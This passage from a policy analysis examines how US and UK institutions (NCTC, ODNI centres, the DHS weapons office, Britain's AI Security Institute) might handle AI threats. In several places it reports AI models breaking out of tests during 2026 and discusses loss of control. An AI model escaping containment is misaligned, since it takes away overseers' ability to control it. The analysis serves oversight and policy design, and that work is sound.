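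The CIA had spotted Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the future hijackers, at a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000, but it did not tell the FBI that he had an American visa. A year later, an informant working with both agencies identified another man at the meeting as Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole. The CIA did not pass that on either, so the FBI's Cole investigators learned only after 11 September that their suspect had met Mihdhar. The Commission remarked that such gaps can emerge "even when there is mutual goodwill".

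The 9/11 Commission's *How to Do It?*, the chapter on reorganising the government, argues that better information sharing would have helped but would not have been enough. It says nobody was in charge of each case, with the ability to draw intelligence from any agency, assign tasks and check on progress. It also distinguishes cooperation, in which one agency defines the problem and asks others for help, from joint action, in which people from several agencies define it together. By that standard, the June 2026 order on AI sets up cooperation, because NSA decides which models are dangerous and consults the other agencies.

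The Commission also pointed out that by 2004 five parts of the government had terrorism analysis units or were building them, and there weren't enough experienced analysts to staff them all. People who can evaluate a frontier AI model are probably scarcer.

### The design in the 2004 law

President George W. Bush created NCTC by executive order in August 2004, and Congress put it into law that December. It grew out of a smaller centre that opened in May 2003 with about three dozen people on loan from other agencies, according to ODNI's *National Counterterrorism Center*. The Commission wanted to keep borrowing staff in this way. An analyst on loan from NSA knows what NSA's files contain and whom to ask about them.

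The U.S. Code's *National Counterterrorism Center* section sets out the rest of the design:

1. **Access.** NCTC analyses all the intelligence the government holds on terrorism, except what concerns purely domestic terrorists.

2. **Assessment.** It has "primary responsibility" for net assessments, which weigh an enemy's capabilities and intentions against the country's defences. Other agencies may still write their own.

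3. **Planning.** It draws up plans that combine diplomatic, financial, military and police work, gives each agency a part, and monitors whether the agencies do it. It may not direct the operations themselves.

4. **Reporting.** The director answers to the DNI on budgets and intelligence, and to the president on the planning of joint operations. The DNI settles disputes with other agencies, whose heads can appeal to the president.

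5. **Independence.** The Senate confirms the director, who may not hold any other job in the executive branch.

This is weaker than what the Commission asked for. It wanted NCTC's head to have a say in who ran counterterrorism at the CIA, the FBI and elsewhere, so that NCTC would not end up with "great nominal authority and little real power". The law on NCTC gives its director no such say. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) notes that NCTC never took on the full operational role the Commission intended.

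The Commission itself warned that a strong centre might concentrate too much power in one place. The Heritage Foundation's *Intelligence Recommendations Bear Scrutiny* argued in 2004 that the proposed centre might weaken strategic intelligence, and that the new Department of Homeland Security should house it.

### The airliner bombing attempt of 25 December 2009

NCTC had existed for five years when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up a Northwest Airlines flight as it descended towards Detroit. The bomb failed and the plane landed safely. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists fourteen points at which the government went wrong.

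Several of the failures came before anyone could have combined the intelligence. After meeting Abdulmutallab's father, American embassy officials in Nigeria recommended putting the son on the No Fly List. Staff at CIA headquarters and in NCTC's watchlisting office decided that the evidence justified only an entry in a general database. The State Department did not revoke his visa, which a more flexible search would probably have found. NSA had reports that partly identified him but, in line with its policy, did not nominate him for a watchlist. An FBI analyst could not open relevant reports because her computer profile had the wrong settings.

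The committee concluded that NCTC's staff, by contrast, had both the responsibility and the capability to connect the reports. But NCTC had too few analysts and had not told them to track every threat to the United States from al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. Like analysts at the CIA and NSA, they focused on attacks the group might carry out in Yemen. The watchlisting office processed the records it received and did not look for more.

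Two Republican members of the committee, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, went further in a separate statement. NCTC's daily threat report covered only the most serious threats, they wrote, and no single office there examined the rest. Analysts had to search many databases one by one and link what they found from memory. When the committee asked who was responsible for piecing together intelligence about threats, NCTC replied that "no one entity" in the intelligence community had sole responsibility, although Congress had created NCTC largely to give one body that job.

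Accounts differed on what kind of failure this was. The DNI at the time, Dennis Blair, said the agencies had shared the intelligence but had not understood it. The 9/11 Commission's two chairmen also blamed analysis, according to ASIS's *9-11 Commission Co-Chairs* (2010). Chambliss and Burr replied that some of the faults were the same ones investigators had found after 2001. There is evidence for both views. The CIA did not circulate key reporting until after the attempt, but the two senators say NCTC could already see everything relevant, so the problem there, at least, was that nobody had the job of looking for it.

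The centre's successes are mostly secret, so one near miss is not a fair measure of its work. The committee also acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight, since the clues were scattered among thousands of reports and other threats had seemed more pressing. But a centre for AI threats would face the same difficulty. Anthropic's first search of its test transcripts missed one of the break-ins by its models, even though the company knew what it was looking for.

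### The other centres and the 2025 reorganisation

ODNI also came to house centres for other subjects. Three of them are relevant to AI.

The Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center combined the agencies' intelligence with commercial reporting on cyberattacks. A presidential directive made it the lead agency for intelligence support during significant cyber incidents, according to ODNI's *Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center*.

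Congress assigned the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center to warn about foreign biological threats, including diseases that could cause a pandemic, and to share that intelligence with public health officials who had clearances. Of the existing bodies, the center was probably the best placed to compare an AI model's biological abilities with what was known about people seeking biological weapons.

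The Foreign Malign Influence Center dealt with covert attempts by other governments to sway Americans. The Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community’s Foreign Malign Influence Center* describes a staff of analysts from across the agencies, with access to all the intelligence they needed. During the 2024 election, the center worked with the FBI and CISA on regular public updates about foreign propaganda, according to The Cipher Brief.

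In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, announced a reorganisation called ODNI 2.0. ODNI said it had become "bloated" and that tasks outside its mandate had distracted it. The plan was to move the core functions and expertise of all three centres into ODNI's Mission Integration directorate and the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies.

This has some merit, since the 9/11 Commission had complained about duplication and the council was already writing joint assessments. Critics mainly worried about what would be lost. FDD's *5 Recent Instances of Foreign Malign Influence Threatening U.S. National Security* (2025) called the cut to the influence centre ill-advised, partly because the State Department, Homeland Security and the FBI had made similar cuts. The Cipher Brief's article said the plan had some value but objected to "gutting" the work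 on cyber and foreign influence. It also said the director had falsely equated the influence centre's work with censorship of Americans.

Congress has also amended the U.S. Code to remove the wording that established the biosecurity centre and give the centre's tasks to "the Director", apparently the DNI. The law once called for a primary organisation to integrate intelligence on proliferation, but now calls only for that intelligence to be integrated. The Director still has the duty, but a task is easier to neglect when it has no staff or head of its own.

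The three centres that ODNI broke up included the biosecurity and influence centres, although Congress had provided for both by statute. A statute therefore seems to offer weaker protection than the history of the National Cyber Director suggests. ODNI did not break up NCTC, whose statute is more detailed and requires a Senate-confirmed director, but NCTC may have survived mainly because few politicians want to be seen cutting counterterrorism.

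### ODNI in 2026

In June Bill Pulte, the acting DNI, fired six people from NCTC's parent office and sent 45 back to the agencies that had lent them, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*. A source told CBS that these people had no tasks or outdated ones. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function*, described the removals as part of a wider effort to shrink the office. A director can remove lent staff in days without dismissing anyone.

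O'Neill (2026), a former CIA official, argued in *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants* that Pulte's appointment suggested the office might now be serving a more political function. Myre (2026) reported in *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* that by September critics were accusing Trump of dismantling much of what the government had built since 2001.

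The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as Pulte's replacement in late July. Clayton has since taken on the Super Intelligence Force, and in November he also took interim charge of the National Cyber Director's office, which Sean Cairncross had led. He is due to hold that post while Kirsten Davies seeks Senate confirmation for it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). One official therefore oversees foreign intelligence, the AI task force and cyber coordination. That could make their work easier to combine for a while, but it depends on one person with very little time. Congress avoided this problem at NCTC by barring its director from holding a second job.

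NCTC still exists. Trump has nominated Joseph Weirsky to lead it, and the Senate Intelligence Committee scheduled a hearing for 18 November, according to Legis1's *Counterterrorism Chief Nominee To Be Vetted In Senate Hearing* (2026).

### Company records and the limits on intelligence work at home

NCTC can access only information that the government already has. That was enough in 2009, because all the relevant information was in government files. In the Hugging Face case, it was on the servers of two private companies. A centre with NCTC's powers could have searched every federal database and found nothing until Hugging Face contacted the authorities.

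The cyber centre is the closest precedent, since it used commercial intelligence and worked with industry. But security firms sell reports about other people's attacks, while an AI developer would be reporting failures of its own product, so voluntary cooperation is less likely to be enough.

An intelligence centre would face legal limits on collecting the information itself. The 1947 law that founded the CIA denies the agency police and subpoena powers and any role in internal security. Executive Order 12333, which has governed the intelligence agencies since 1981, lets them collect information about "United States persons", a term that covers most American companies as well as citizens, only under procedures approved by the attorney general. These rules became much stricter after Congress found in the 1970s that the agencies had spied on protesters and other Americans within the United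 States.

The law on NCTC contains a compromise that might be useful for AI. The FBI leads on purely domestic terrorism, but NCTC may receive the domestic intelligence it needs, subject to the law and guidelines. Executive Order 12333 also allows agencies to collect information that is public or that the person concerned consents to provide. An AI centre could therefore study a company's logs if the company volunteered them. If the company refused, the centre would have no more right to them than CAISI has.

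Even lawful work can become politically damaging when it involves Americans. The influence centre worked on foreign propaganda, and officials still accused it of censorship. A centre that spent most of its time on a few large American companies would attract more suspicion, some of it justified.

The lack of an enemy causes a different problem, because a net assessment starts by identifying an enemy. A CIA analyst would have had little to add on the Hugging Face break-in. The useful questions were how often models behave this way, which safeguards failed and what a more capable model might reach. Engineers and accident investigators are better at answering them.

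### How an AI version would work

The 9/11 Commission explained its design for NCTC with an imaginary suspect on the way to Bangkok, and a similar example can be given for AI. Suppose CAISI finds that a new model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a biological weapon. In a centre built like NCTC, a scientist on loan from an Energy Department laboratory would judge whether that step had stopped earlier attempts. A CIA analyst would know which foreign groups had tried, and someone from the FBI would know of suspicious activity at home. Together they would write one assessment of who might use the model, how likely that was and how soon. The centre's planners would then ask Commerce to approach the developer and health officials to prepare, and would check that both had done so.

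Almost all of this could work under existing powers. A president could order CAISI and the laboratories to share their results, as Biden did in 2024. The same approach should also work for AI-enabled cyberattacks, the theft of models and surprises from foreign programmes, where much of the missing information belongs to one agency or another.

An AI centre based on NCTC would work less well if a developer's internal model escaped from a test. The centre would first have to hear about the escape. The most useful part of NCTC to copy might then be its role as a "shared knowledge bank" on terrorists, though the centre would keep records of incidents instead of people. With records of the summer's escapes from all four companies, it could look for a common cause and estimate the chance of something worse. Its planners would have much less to do, because they could only assign tasks that agencies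 have the power to carry out, and no agency has a clear power to make a developer stop a test.

The rule that NCTC cannot direct operations would transfer easily to an AI body, and might even help keep companies candid. The reporting line to the president also seems worth copying, given how little attention CAISI's findings received in June. NCTC's director reports to the president only on planning, so the AI body's reporting line would have to cover assessments.

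Staff on loan would ease the shortage of experts and avoid some of the limits on federal pay. The Energy Department laboratories, NSA and CAISI could each lend people without losing them permanently. After what happened at ODNI in June, though, Congress would do well to set fixed terms for these assignments and fund a permanent core staff. Some of the core staff should be explicitly assigned to read the reports that nobody considers urgent.

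## The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office and its closure

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) once had a single office for CBRN threats that wrote assessments, bought detection equipment and helped cities prepare. The first Trump administration set up this office, the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD), in 2017. In 2024 it wrote a study for the president on how AI could help people make such weapons. Two years later Congress and the second Trump administration closed it.

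### The merger and the 2018 law

DHS created the office by merging existing parts of the department, effective 5 December 2017. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Sherman, 2024) lists these as the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, most of the Office of Health Affairs, the CBRN policy staff from the Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans, and some of the Office of Operations Coordination. Tina Won Sherman is a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

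A year later Congress established the office in law with the *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Act of 2018*. The act required the office to develop the department's strategy for detecting unauthorised CBRN materials in the United States and protecting the country against attacks using them. An assistant secretary appointed by the president would lead the office, serve as the secretary's main adviser on the subject and coordinate the department's work. The secretary could ask the Defense and Energy departments, the intelligence agencies and others to lend experts.

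The Act gave the assistant secretary no control over anyone else's staff, money or functions, inside or outside DHS. Congress had given NCTC a right to see other agencies' intelligence, but the Act added no such right. It also required the office to close in December 2023, five years after enactment, unless Congress renewed it.

### Threat assessments and radiation detectors

By 2024 the office was requesting $418 million a year and had posts for 259 federal staff, according to Callahan (2024), in *Securing our Nation from WMDs*. Mary Ellen Callahan, then its assistant secretary, told a House subcommittee that its intelligence division wrote a yearly threat assessment for senior officials and had produced 263 intelligence products in fiscal year 2023. The division covered domestic as well as foreign threats. Another team combined information on threats, vulnerabilities and likely consequences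 to show where the country was least prepared. The office was one of the few places in government already assessing CBRN threats and the country's preparedness for them, which nobody does for AI.

Most of the office's work was practical. It managed BioWatch, a network of about 600 air samplers in more than 30 areas, meant to give early warning of an airborne biological attack. Its Securing the Cities programme trained and equipped local police and firefighters to find radioactive material. Between 2019 and 2021 it bought more than 38,000 handheld radiation detectors for other federal agencies.

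Those purchases gave the office some influence. Officials at the Coast Guard and at Customs and Border Protection (CBP) told GAO that their agencies would be worse at finding smuggled nuclear material without the equipment and software the office had helped them obtain.

The office had much less influence when it needed other agencies to change their work. In August 2018, GAO found that several parts of DHS were separately buying chemical detectors or helping cities prepare for chemical attacks, with no department-wide direction. GAO recommended a common strategy. The office issued one in December 2019, but the plan for carrying it out, which involved 16 parts of the department, took until September 2021.

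### The 2024 study of AI and CBRN threats

In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told DHS to coordinate with the Energy Department and the White House science office to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop CBRN weapons, and how AI might help counter them. CWMD wrote the report for the secretary, with contributions from AI companies, academics and outside model evaluators, according to CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI's Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024).

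The office finished the 24-page report in late April 2024. DHS published only excerpts at first and released the rest in June. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* describes it in the most detail.

The main warning was that AI could make CBRN attacks easier to plan and carry out. An attacker would still need somewhere to make the weapon, but Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reports a concern that someone could use cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, to develop parts of a weapon without attracting attention.

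The office also found that AI companies took different approaches to safety, and that there was "inconsistent access" to expertise on chemical and biological threats. This is a serious problem because a company that wants to stop its model from helping to make a nerve agent has to know which questions are dangerous, and some of the people who know work in government and can't discuss it freely. Callahan told FedScoop that the companies wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

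The law could not replace that expertise. The report noted that the country had no overall legal framework for overseeing AI research, and that chemical and biological security rules had known limits. The main federal programme for security at chemical plants had lapsed in July 2023, so DHS could no longer inspect the plants or require them to report dangerous chemicals.

The office's recommendations included the following:

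- **Testing.** The government should create standard questions for language models and set thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". Outside evaluators should test models before release under a common framework, and someone should collect reports of hazards afterwards.
- **Expertise.** Evaluators who pass background checks or hold clearances should receive government training on CBRN threats, including particular high-risk materials.
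- **Data.** Officials should decide which sensitive information, such as genetic sequences linked to how a pathogen causes disease, to keep out of public databases that AI could train on.
- **Laboratories and suppliers.** Biological laboratories should consider naming an official to watch the point where a digital design becomes a physical substance. The report also raised customer checks for high-risk tools and services.
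- **Government.** Agencies should add AI to the national biodefence plan and agree on what to classify.

The training proposal was probably the most useful of these because it addressed the shortage of expertise directly. The testing proposal was vaguer, and FedScoop could not tell from the report what it would involve. Much of the plan also built on companies' voluntary promises to the White House, so carrying it out depended on their cooperation and the president's continued interest.

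### What became of the recommendations

Biden took up part of the testing proposal in NSM-25, which called for a roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests, due in May 2025. By then Trump had revoked the order that prompted the 2024 study, and it is unclear whether the agencies finished the roadmap.

CAISI has since done similar work, including the DualChem benchmark with Scale AI and the draft guide to measuring uplift. The report may have influenced these projects, but they also follow from CAISI's own assignments. Neither has led to a public threshold for when a model's answers on chemistry or biology become unacceptable.

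Public accounts of what agencies did with the other recommendations are hard to find. A report to the president can suggest work for a dozen organisations, but someone then has to keep checking whether they have done it. CWMD was the natural body to do this, but within a year of the report's publication its survival was in doubt.

### Low morale and doubtful programmes

The office's staff gave it some of the worst scores in the federal government. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, ranks federal workplaces using staff surveys. CWMD came last of more than 400 units in 2019, according to FEDweek, and 430th of 432 in 2022. Its score rose by seven points in 2023, but scores elsewhere also rose, and it still came 457th of 459, according to Federal News Network's *How one DHS office is trying to bounce back amid low morale*.

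The merger caused some of this. Officials told GAO that one of the old offices had worked with physicists and police on detecting and preventing attacks, while another had worked with public health officials on preparing for them and responding. The staff did not easily become one team. The office also had three acting heads before Callahan became its first permanent assistant secretary in August 2023, almost five years after the Act. Employees said the acting heads' different visions had left them confused about the office's mission. In July 2022, DHS partly undid the merger by moving the chief medical officer into a separate health office.

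The programmes had problems too. DHS set up BioWatch in a hurry in 2003, and the National Academies concluded in 2011 that the department had not tested it enough. Gilmer reports in *DHS Revamps Health Office as Lawmakers Plan Broader Overhaul* that GAO found BioWatch did not monitor all the agents it was supposed to detect. The office started a replacement in 2019, but GAO warned that it might produce more false alarms and that the office was not properly checking whether the technology was ready. Callahan defended BioWatch as reliable and said laboratories validated its results.

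New radiation monitors for ports were late. In tests they also gave more nuisance alarms than expected, although reducing those alarms was a key reason for buying them. After GAO objected, the office dropped a planned second round of purchases.

For AI policy, the more worrying complaint is that the office neglected threat assessment in its early years. The Los Angeles Times spoke to more than 30 current and former employees and contractors, and reported that DHS had quietly dismantled or cut back several counterterrorism programmes. Leaders of both parties on the House and Senate homeland security committees then demanded answers, according to HSToday's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Homeland Security Committee Leaders Press DHS on Reported Changes*. Walker (2021) writes in *Examining the DHS Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, an account of a July 2021 House hearing, that the office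 had disbanded risk assessments.

Callahan's testimony suggests that the office had rebuilt this work by 2024. GAO also reported progress elsewhere. DHS had carried out nine of GAO's 13 earlier recommendations and part of another, but GAO had just made five more. The office was improving slowly from a very low starting point.

### The lapse of 2023

The office reached its five-year limit during this recovery. The House had voted to extend it, but the Senate did not, and Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS* attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul's procedural moves. By October 2023 the Biden administration was campaigning to save hundreds of jobs. Callahan told lawmakers about an "emotionally fraught" staff meeting, according to Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office's salvation* (2023). DHS prepared to offer employees other posts in case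 the office closed.

The office lost its legal authority in December but stayed open because Congress kept funding it. The uncertainty still drove staff away. Between October 2023 and February 2024, 24 federal employees left, about a tenth of the total. Half of them left in December, more than three times the usual monthly number. Callahan estimated that the office lost over 300 years of combined experience through these departures. It hired about 30 people in the following months, but specialist expertise takes longer to replace.

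### How the administration and Congress closed it

In April 2025 Talking Points Memo reported that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, was close to shutting the office. The publication argued in *A Bit of Hesitation* that the office's record had little to do with the planned closure, and that its lapsed authorisation had made it an easy target. The administration then asked Congress, in its budget request for 2026, for permission to close the office.

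DHS needed permission because its spending laws have long barred it from using its money to reorganise itself without explicit approval. Congress granted an exception in section 513 of the 2026 law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026). The exception refers to an explanatory statement, found in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, for who gets what. The table adds up the amounts in that statement.

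| New home within DHS | Main functions received | 2026 funding |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | Training, Securing the Cities, biological support, operational support | $216.7 million |
| Office of the Secretary | CBRN risk assessment, planning of detection systems, biosurveillance centre | $57.2 million |
| Science and Technology Directorate | Research, forensics, development of detectors | $54.4 million |
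| Customs and Border Protection | Radiation monitors at ports, handheld detectors | $42.1 million |
| Coast Guard, Secret Service and Transportation Security Administration | Portable detectors | $4.6 million |

The total is about $375 million, $43 million less than the office requested for the previous year, so most of the funding for its work continued. *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026) reported on 19 May that the office no longer existed and that its training group had moved to FEMA.

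The risk assessors went to the Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans, which had lost its CBRN policy staff to the 2017 merger. Congress told the secretary to appoint a senior career official there as coordinator for the whole department, and to brief the appropriations committees within 90 days on how DHS would avoid "degradation" of the office's work.

Nobody clearly inherited the AI work. The statement has no line for it or for the intelligence division that wrote the yearly threat assessment. Congress asked DHS for a briefing on AI, but it concerns the department's own use of AI. The new coordinator could take on AI threats as part of CBRN risk assessment and would be a sensible choice, but has no explicit instruction to do so.

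The White House soon had reason to want that expertise. In August 2026 it was working to strengthen defences against biological attack, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). Former officials said that as many as 30 people had once worked on biological security at the White House. Staff cuts early in Trump's second term had depleted its biosecurity expertise, just as officials were growing more worried that AI could help people create deadly pathogens.

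### Whether dispersing the work helps or harms

There is a reasonable case for the closure. CBP runs the radiation monitors at ports, so it makes sense for CBP to buy them, particularly after CWMD ordered ones that CBP found unsatisfactory. FEMA already provides much of the department's training. Coyle, who writes about chemical security, thinks both transfers are sensible. Some lawmakers had proposed moving functions elsewhere as early as 2021. The merger was also partly undone within five years, so the combined offices were probably not a natural fit.

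Before the closure, Callahan replied in The Hill's *The US can't afford to dismantle DHS's Weapons of Mass Destruction Office* that the office's real value was the relationships it built. In Seattle, she wrote, BioWatch committees were the only place where public health and public safety leaders met regularly, and that group was the first to detect COVID-19 in the United States. The office had also brought trained teams to the Indianapolis 500 race from as far away as Massachusetts and Florida. Its work took less than 1 percent of the DHS budget.

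She was defending her own former office, and the Seattle example is weaker than it looks because BioWatch was not designed to find that virus. GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) reports that state and local partners also wanted more communication from DHS and more regular meetings. Still, her argument applies well to work that crosses agencies. FEMA can keep the Seattle committees going, but it is less likely to notice that a new AI model makes a particular chemical easier to produce and then ask CBP to look for the ingredients.

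That now falls to the coordinator. Coyle expects this work to have considerably less influence within the department under a career official than under a presidential appointee. A career official might improve on the acting heads by staying longer, but will find it harder to persuade the head of CBP or the Coast Guard to change priorities, which even an assistant secretary struggled to do.

Dispersal therefore seems likely to help with equipment and training but harm assessment. The government could have kept a small assessment office with its own head and dispersed the rest. Risk assessment and planning detection systems together account for only $33 million of the $375 million.

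### Mandate, management and political support

Several of the office's problems were failures of management. A better manager could have collected proper data on Securing the Cities, tested new technology before buying it and dealt with bad supervisors. The office eventually did some of this with the powers it already had. Low morale was also mostly a management failure, since it was already at its worst in 2019, long before anyone had to worry about the office's legal authority running out.

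The office's mandate had flaws that no manager could have fixed. The office was responsible for coordinating agencies that were free to ignore it, and progress on chemical defence was slow as a result. Congress also gave it both a small assessment job and a large purchasing job. An office with both will tend to focus on the contracts, and the early neglect of risk assessments is consistent with this but does not prove it. The mandate also fell short on AI, because the office could advise developers but had no power to make them test a model or share the results.

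Weak political support explains the timing of the closure better than either of the other explanations. Many staff left in the month the authorisation ran out, when the office's performance was improving. In testimony three months later, GAO asked for improvements and did not recommend closing the office. Poor performance had left it with few defenders, but many federal offices survive years of poor performance.

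The expiry date was meant to make Congress review the office, a reasonable aim for a new body. Senators drafted a bill in 2022 to clarify the office's duties, but Congress did not pass it, and it did not decide to close the office when the date arrived. Staff spent more than two years in an office that Congress funded but had not renewed. H.R. 9363 would set the same five-year limit for CAISI.

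## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and lead departments

When the Department of Homeland Security broke up its weapons office, it left one career official to coordinate work spread across several agencies. The British government deliberately divides work among agencies. It assigns each serious risk to a lead department, and the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments, keeps the list of risks. Specialist bodies supply the expertise, and the main one for AI is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models.

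### How Britain assigns risks

The Cabinet Office maintains a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes it, minus some of the most sensitive material, as the National Risk Register. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes the procedure, which has four main steps.

1. Officials ask experts inside and outside government which risks to include.

2. A lead department takes ownership of each risk and estimates its impact and how likely it is within the next two to five years.

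3. Panels of scientific and technical experts, each with an independent chair, review the estimates.

4. The government plans for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the risk that is still plausible.

The lead department is also responsible for the response. In a national power cut, the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore supply, and the health and education departments would look after hospitals and schools. The Cabinet Office would coordinate them through a directorate named after COBR, the government's crisis committee. The UK government reviewed this model after the COVID-19 inquiry and kept it, arguing that a second set of experts at the centre of government would make it unclear whom to deal with.

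The second step is the most relevant to AI. A named department has to estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, which is most of a threat assessment. No American agency has to do that for AI threats as a whole. But the British procedure only works for listed risks, and even these can take an unexpected form. Before 2020 the pandemic scenario assumed influenza, but the country faced a coronavirus. Planners have since widened the scenario to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread.

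### AI in the 2026 register

The latest edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines acute risks as sudden events, such as floods and terrorist attacks, and chronic risks as those that do their damage over years. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, like climate change and antibiotic resistance. Departments that own acute risks must show how chronic risks could make them worse. For cyberattacks, the guide notes that AI can automate an attack and reduce the skill an attacker needs.

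The register also has new scenarios for cyberattacks on data centres, water companies and the police. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that each has a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact, which means up to 200 deaths. None of the three scenarios depends on AI. Planning without reference to AI is sensible for some threats, because a water company needs much the same defences whether a person or a model wrote the malicious code.

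It is less useful for loss of control, which the guide lists as neither a new risk nor one of the most significant. The method also fits this threat poorly. Officials assess malicious risks over two years, because such threats change quickly, and accidents over five. A model that escapes from a test has no malicious person behind it, but its abilities may change faster than any terrorist group's.

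In February 2026 someone in Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss of control. Dan Jarvis, answering for the Cabinet Office, did not commit to this but said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept its own AI risk register, which did include such scenarios (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). A second question was about how DSIT defined loss of control and whether other departments used the same definition. In reply, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT and now the minister for AI, referred to models behaving in "unintended or unforeseen ways" and pointed to AISI's research (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

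So DSIT did own the risk of loss of control, in a sense. According to *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (Narayan, 2025), DSIT's senior managers received regular reports on the department's risks, and an audit committee examined them. This is more than the United States has, although outsiders can't see how likely DSIT thought the scenarios were or what it planned to do about them.

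### Who leads after the July reorganisation

Andy Burnham abolished DSIT on his first day as prime minister in July, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’*. AISI and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, as the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce there, with a prime ministerial adviser. The announcement didn't mention DSIT's AI risk register, which probably moved to the Cabinet Office too, since AI strategy did.

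The table gives the most likely lead for each threat. Only part of it rests on published assignments.

| Threat | Probable lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled cyberattack | The digital and culture department for policy; the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for technical defence; other departments for their own sectors | Documented, but how they would share a large attack is less clear |
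| CBRN misuse | Home Office for terrorism; Cabinet Office for coordinating biological security | Inferred from their general duties; the register covers CBRN attacks |
| Loss of control | Cabinet Office | Inferred from the transfer of AI strategy |
| Theft of models; automated AI research; surprise from foreign programmes | Cabinet Office, by default | Inferred; none is among the guide's most significant risks |

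Putting responsibility for AI in the Cabinet Office brings it close to the prime minister and the people who run emergencies. It also weakens a useful check, because the Cabinet Office normally monitors whether lead departments have prepared for their risks, and it would have to monitor its own preparation for loss of control of AI.

The reorganisation also separated AI from cyber policy, which went to the expanded Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, SC Magazine UK reports. Four bodies issued the press release when the government announced new AI defences in October. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies Whitehall, criticised the abolition of DSIT because the department had only just recovered from being set up, and expected the change to cause uncertainty and a loss of focus. Narayan provides some continuity, since he kept the AI brief and now attends Cabinet.

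### The institute's origins, money and connections

Rishi Sunak's government founded AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of its international AI summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" to "Security". Kyle said the new name reflected a focus on risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to SC Magazine UK. The UK government's *Letter AI Security Institute* shows that Kyle also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to test models from any country, whether or not their weights were public.

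Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, which implies an AISI budget of somewhat under $90 million. AISI pays less than AI companies do but has recruited well. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Other countries' institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests.

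The institute has closer ties to the intelligence agencies than CAISI does. The NCSC, its main partner on cyber questions, is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of NSA. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became AISI's interim director. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the institute works with the "national security community". It is not public how much secret intelligence its testers see. Still, someone who has worked at GCHQ knows whom to ask, a practical advantage that CAISI's place in the Commerce Department doesn't provide.

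### From a test result to a bill

One of AISI's 2026 findings can be traced from publication to ministers. In May the institute published measurements of how long a hacking task the best models can finish dependably. From late 2024 onwards, that length had doubled every five months. The latest models were well above that trend. Even at the five-month doubling rate, the length of these tasks would have more than quadrupled between the risk registers of August 2025 and July 2026.

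On 7 September, Narayan cited this result in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), when explaining why the government was acting. Narayan said AISI would supply evidence for a review of whether the country's cyber security rules should include more on autonomous AI. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to deal with loss of control and get near misses reported. A week later, the government tabled an amendment.

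Those steps are on the record, but the link between the May result and the amendment is only inferred. Much more of Narayan's statement was about the summer's break-ins, which would probably have forced some response anyway. The test results may instead have mattered by suggesting that the break-ins were part of a trend and would get worse.

Findings can also reach the public much faster. IT Security Guru's *UK Government Sound Alarm Over AI Security Risk* (2026) reported that eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos, ministers and the NCSC wrote to business leaders about a "new generation of AI models" that could do work once reserved for rare experts. Many findings, like those that OpenAI and Anthropic credited to AISI this year, go straight to the developer, who can fix a weakness before release without a minister's decision. The institute probably does the most immediate good this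 way, though the developer decides whether the fix is good enough.

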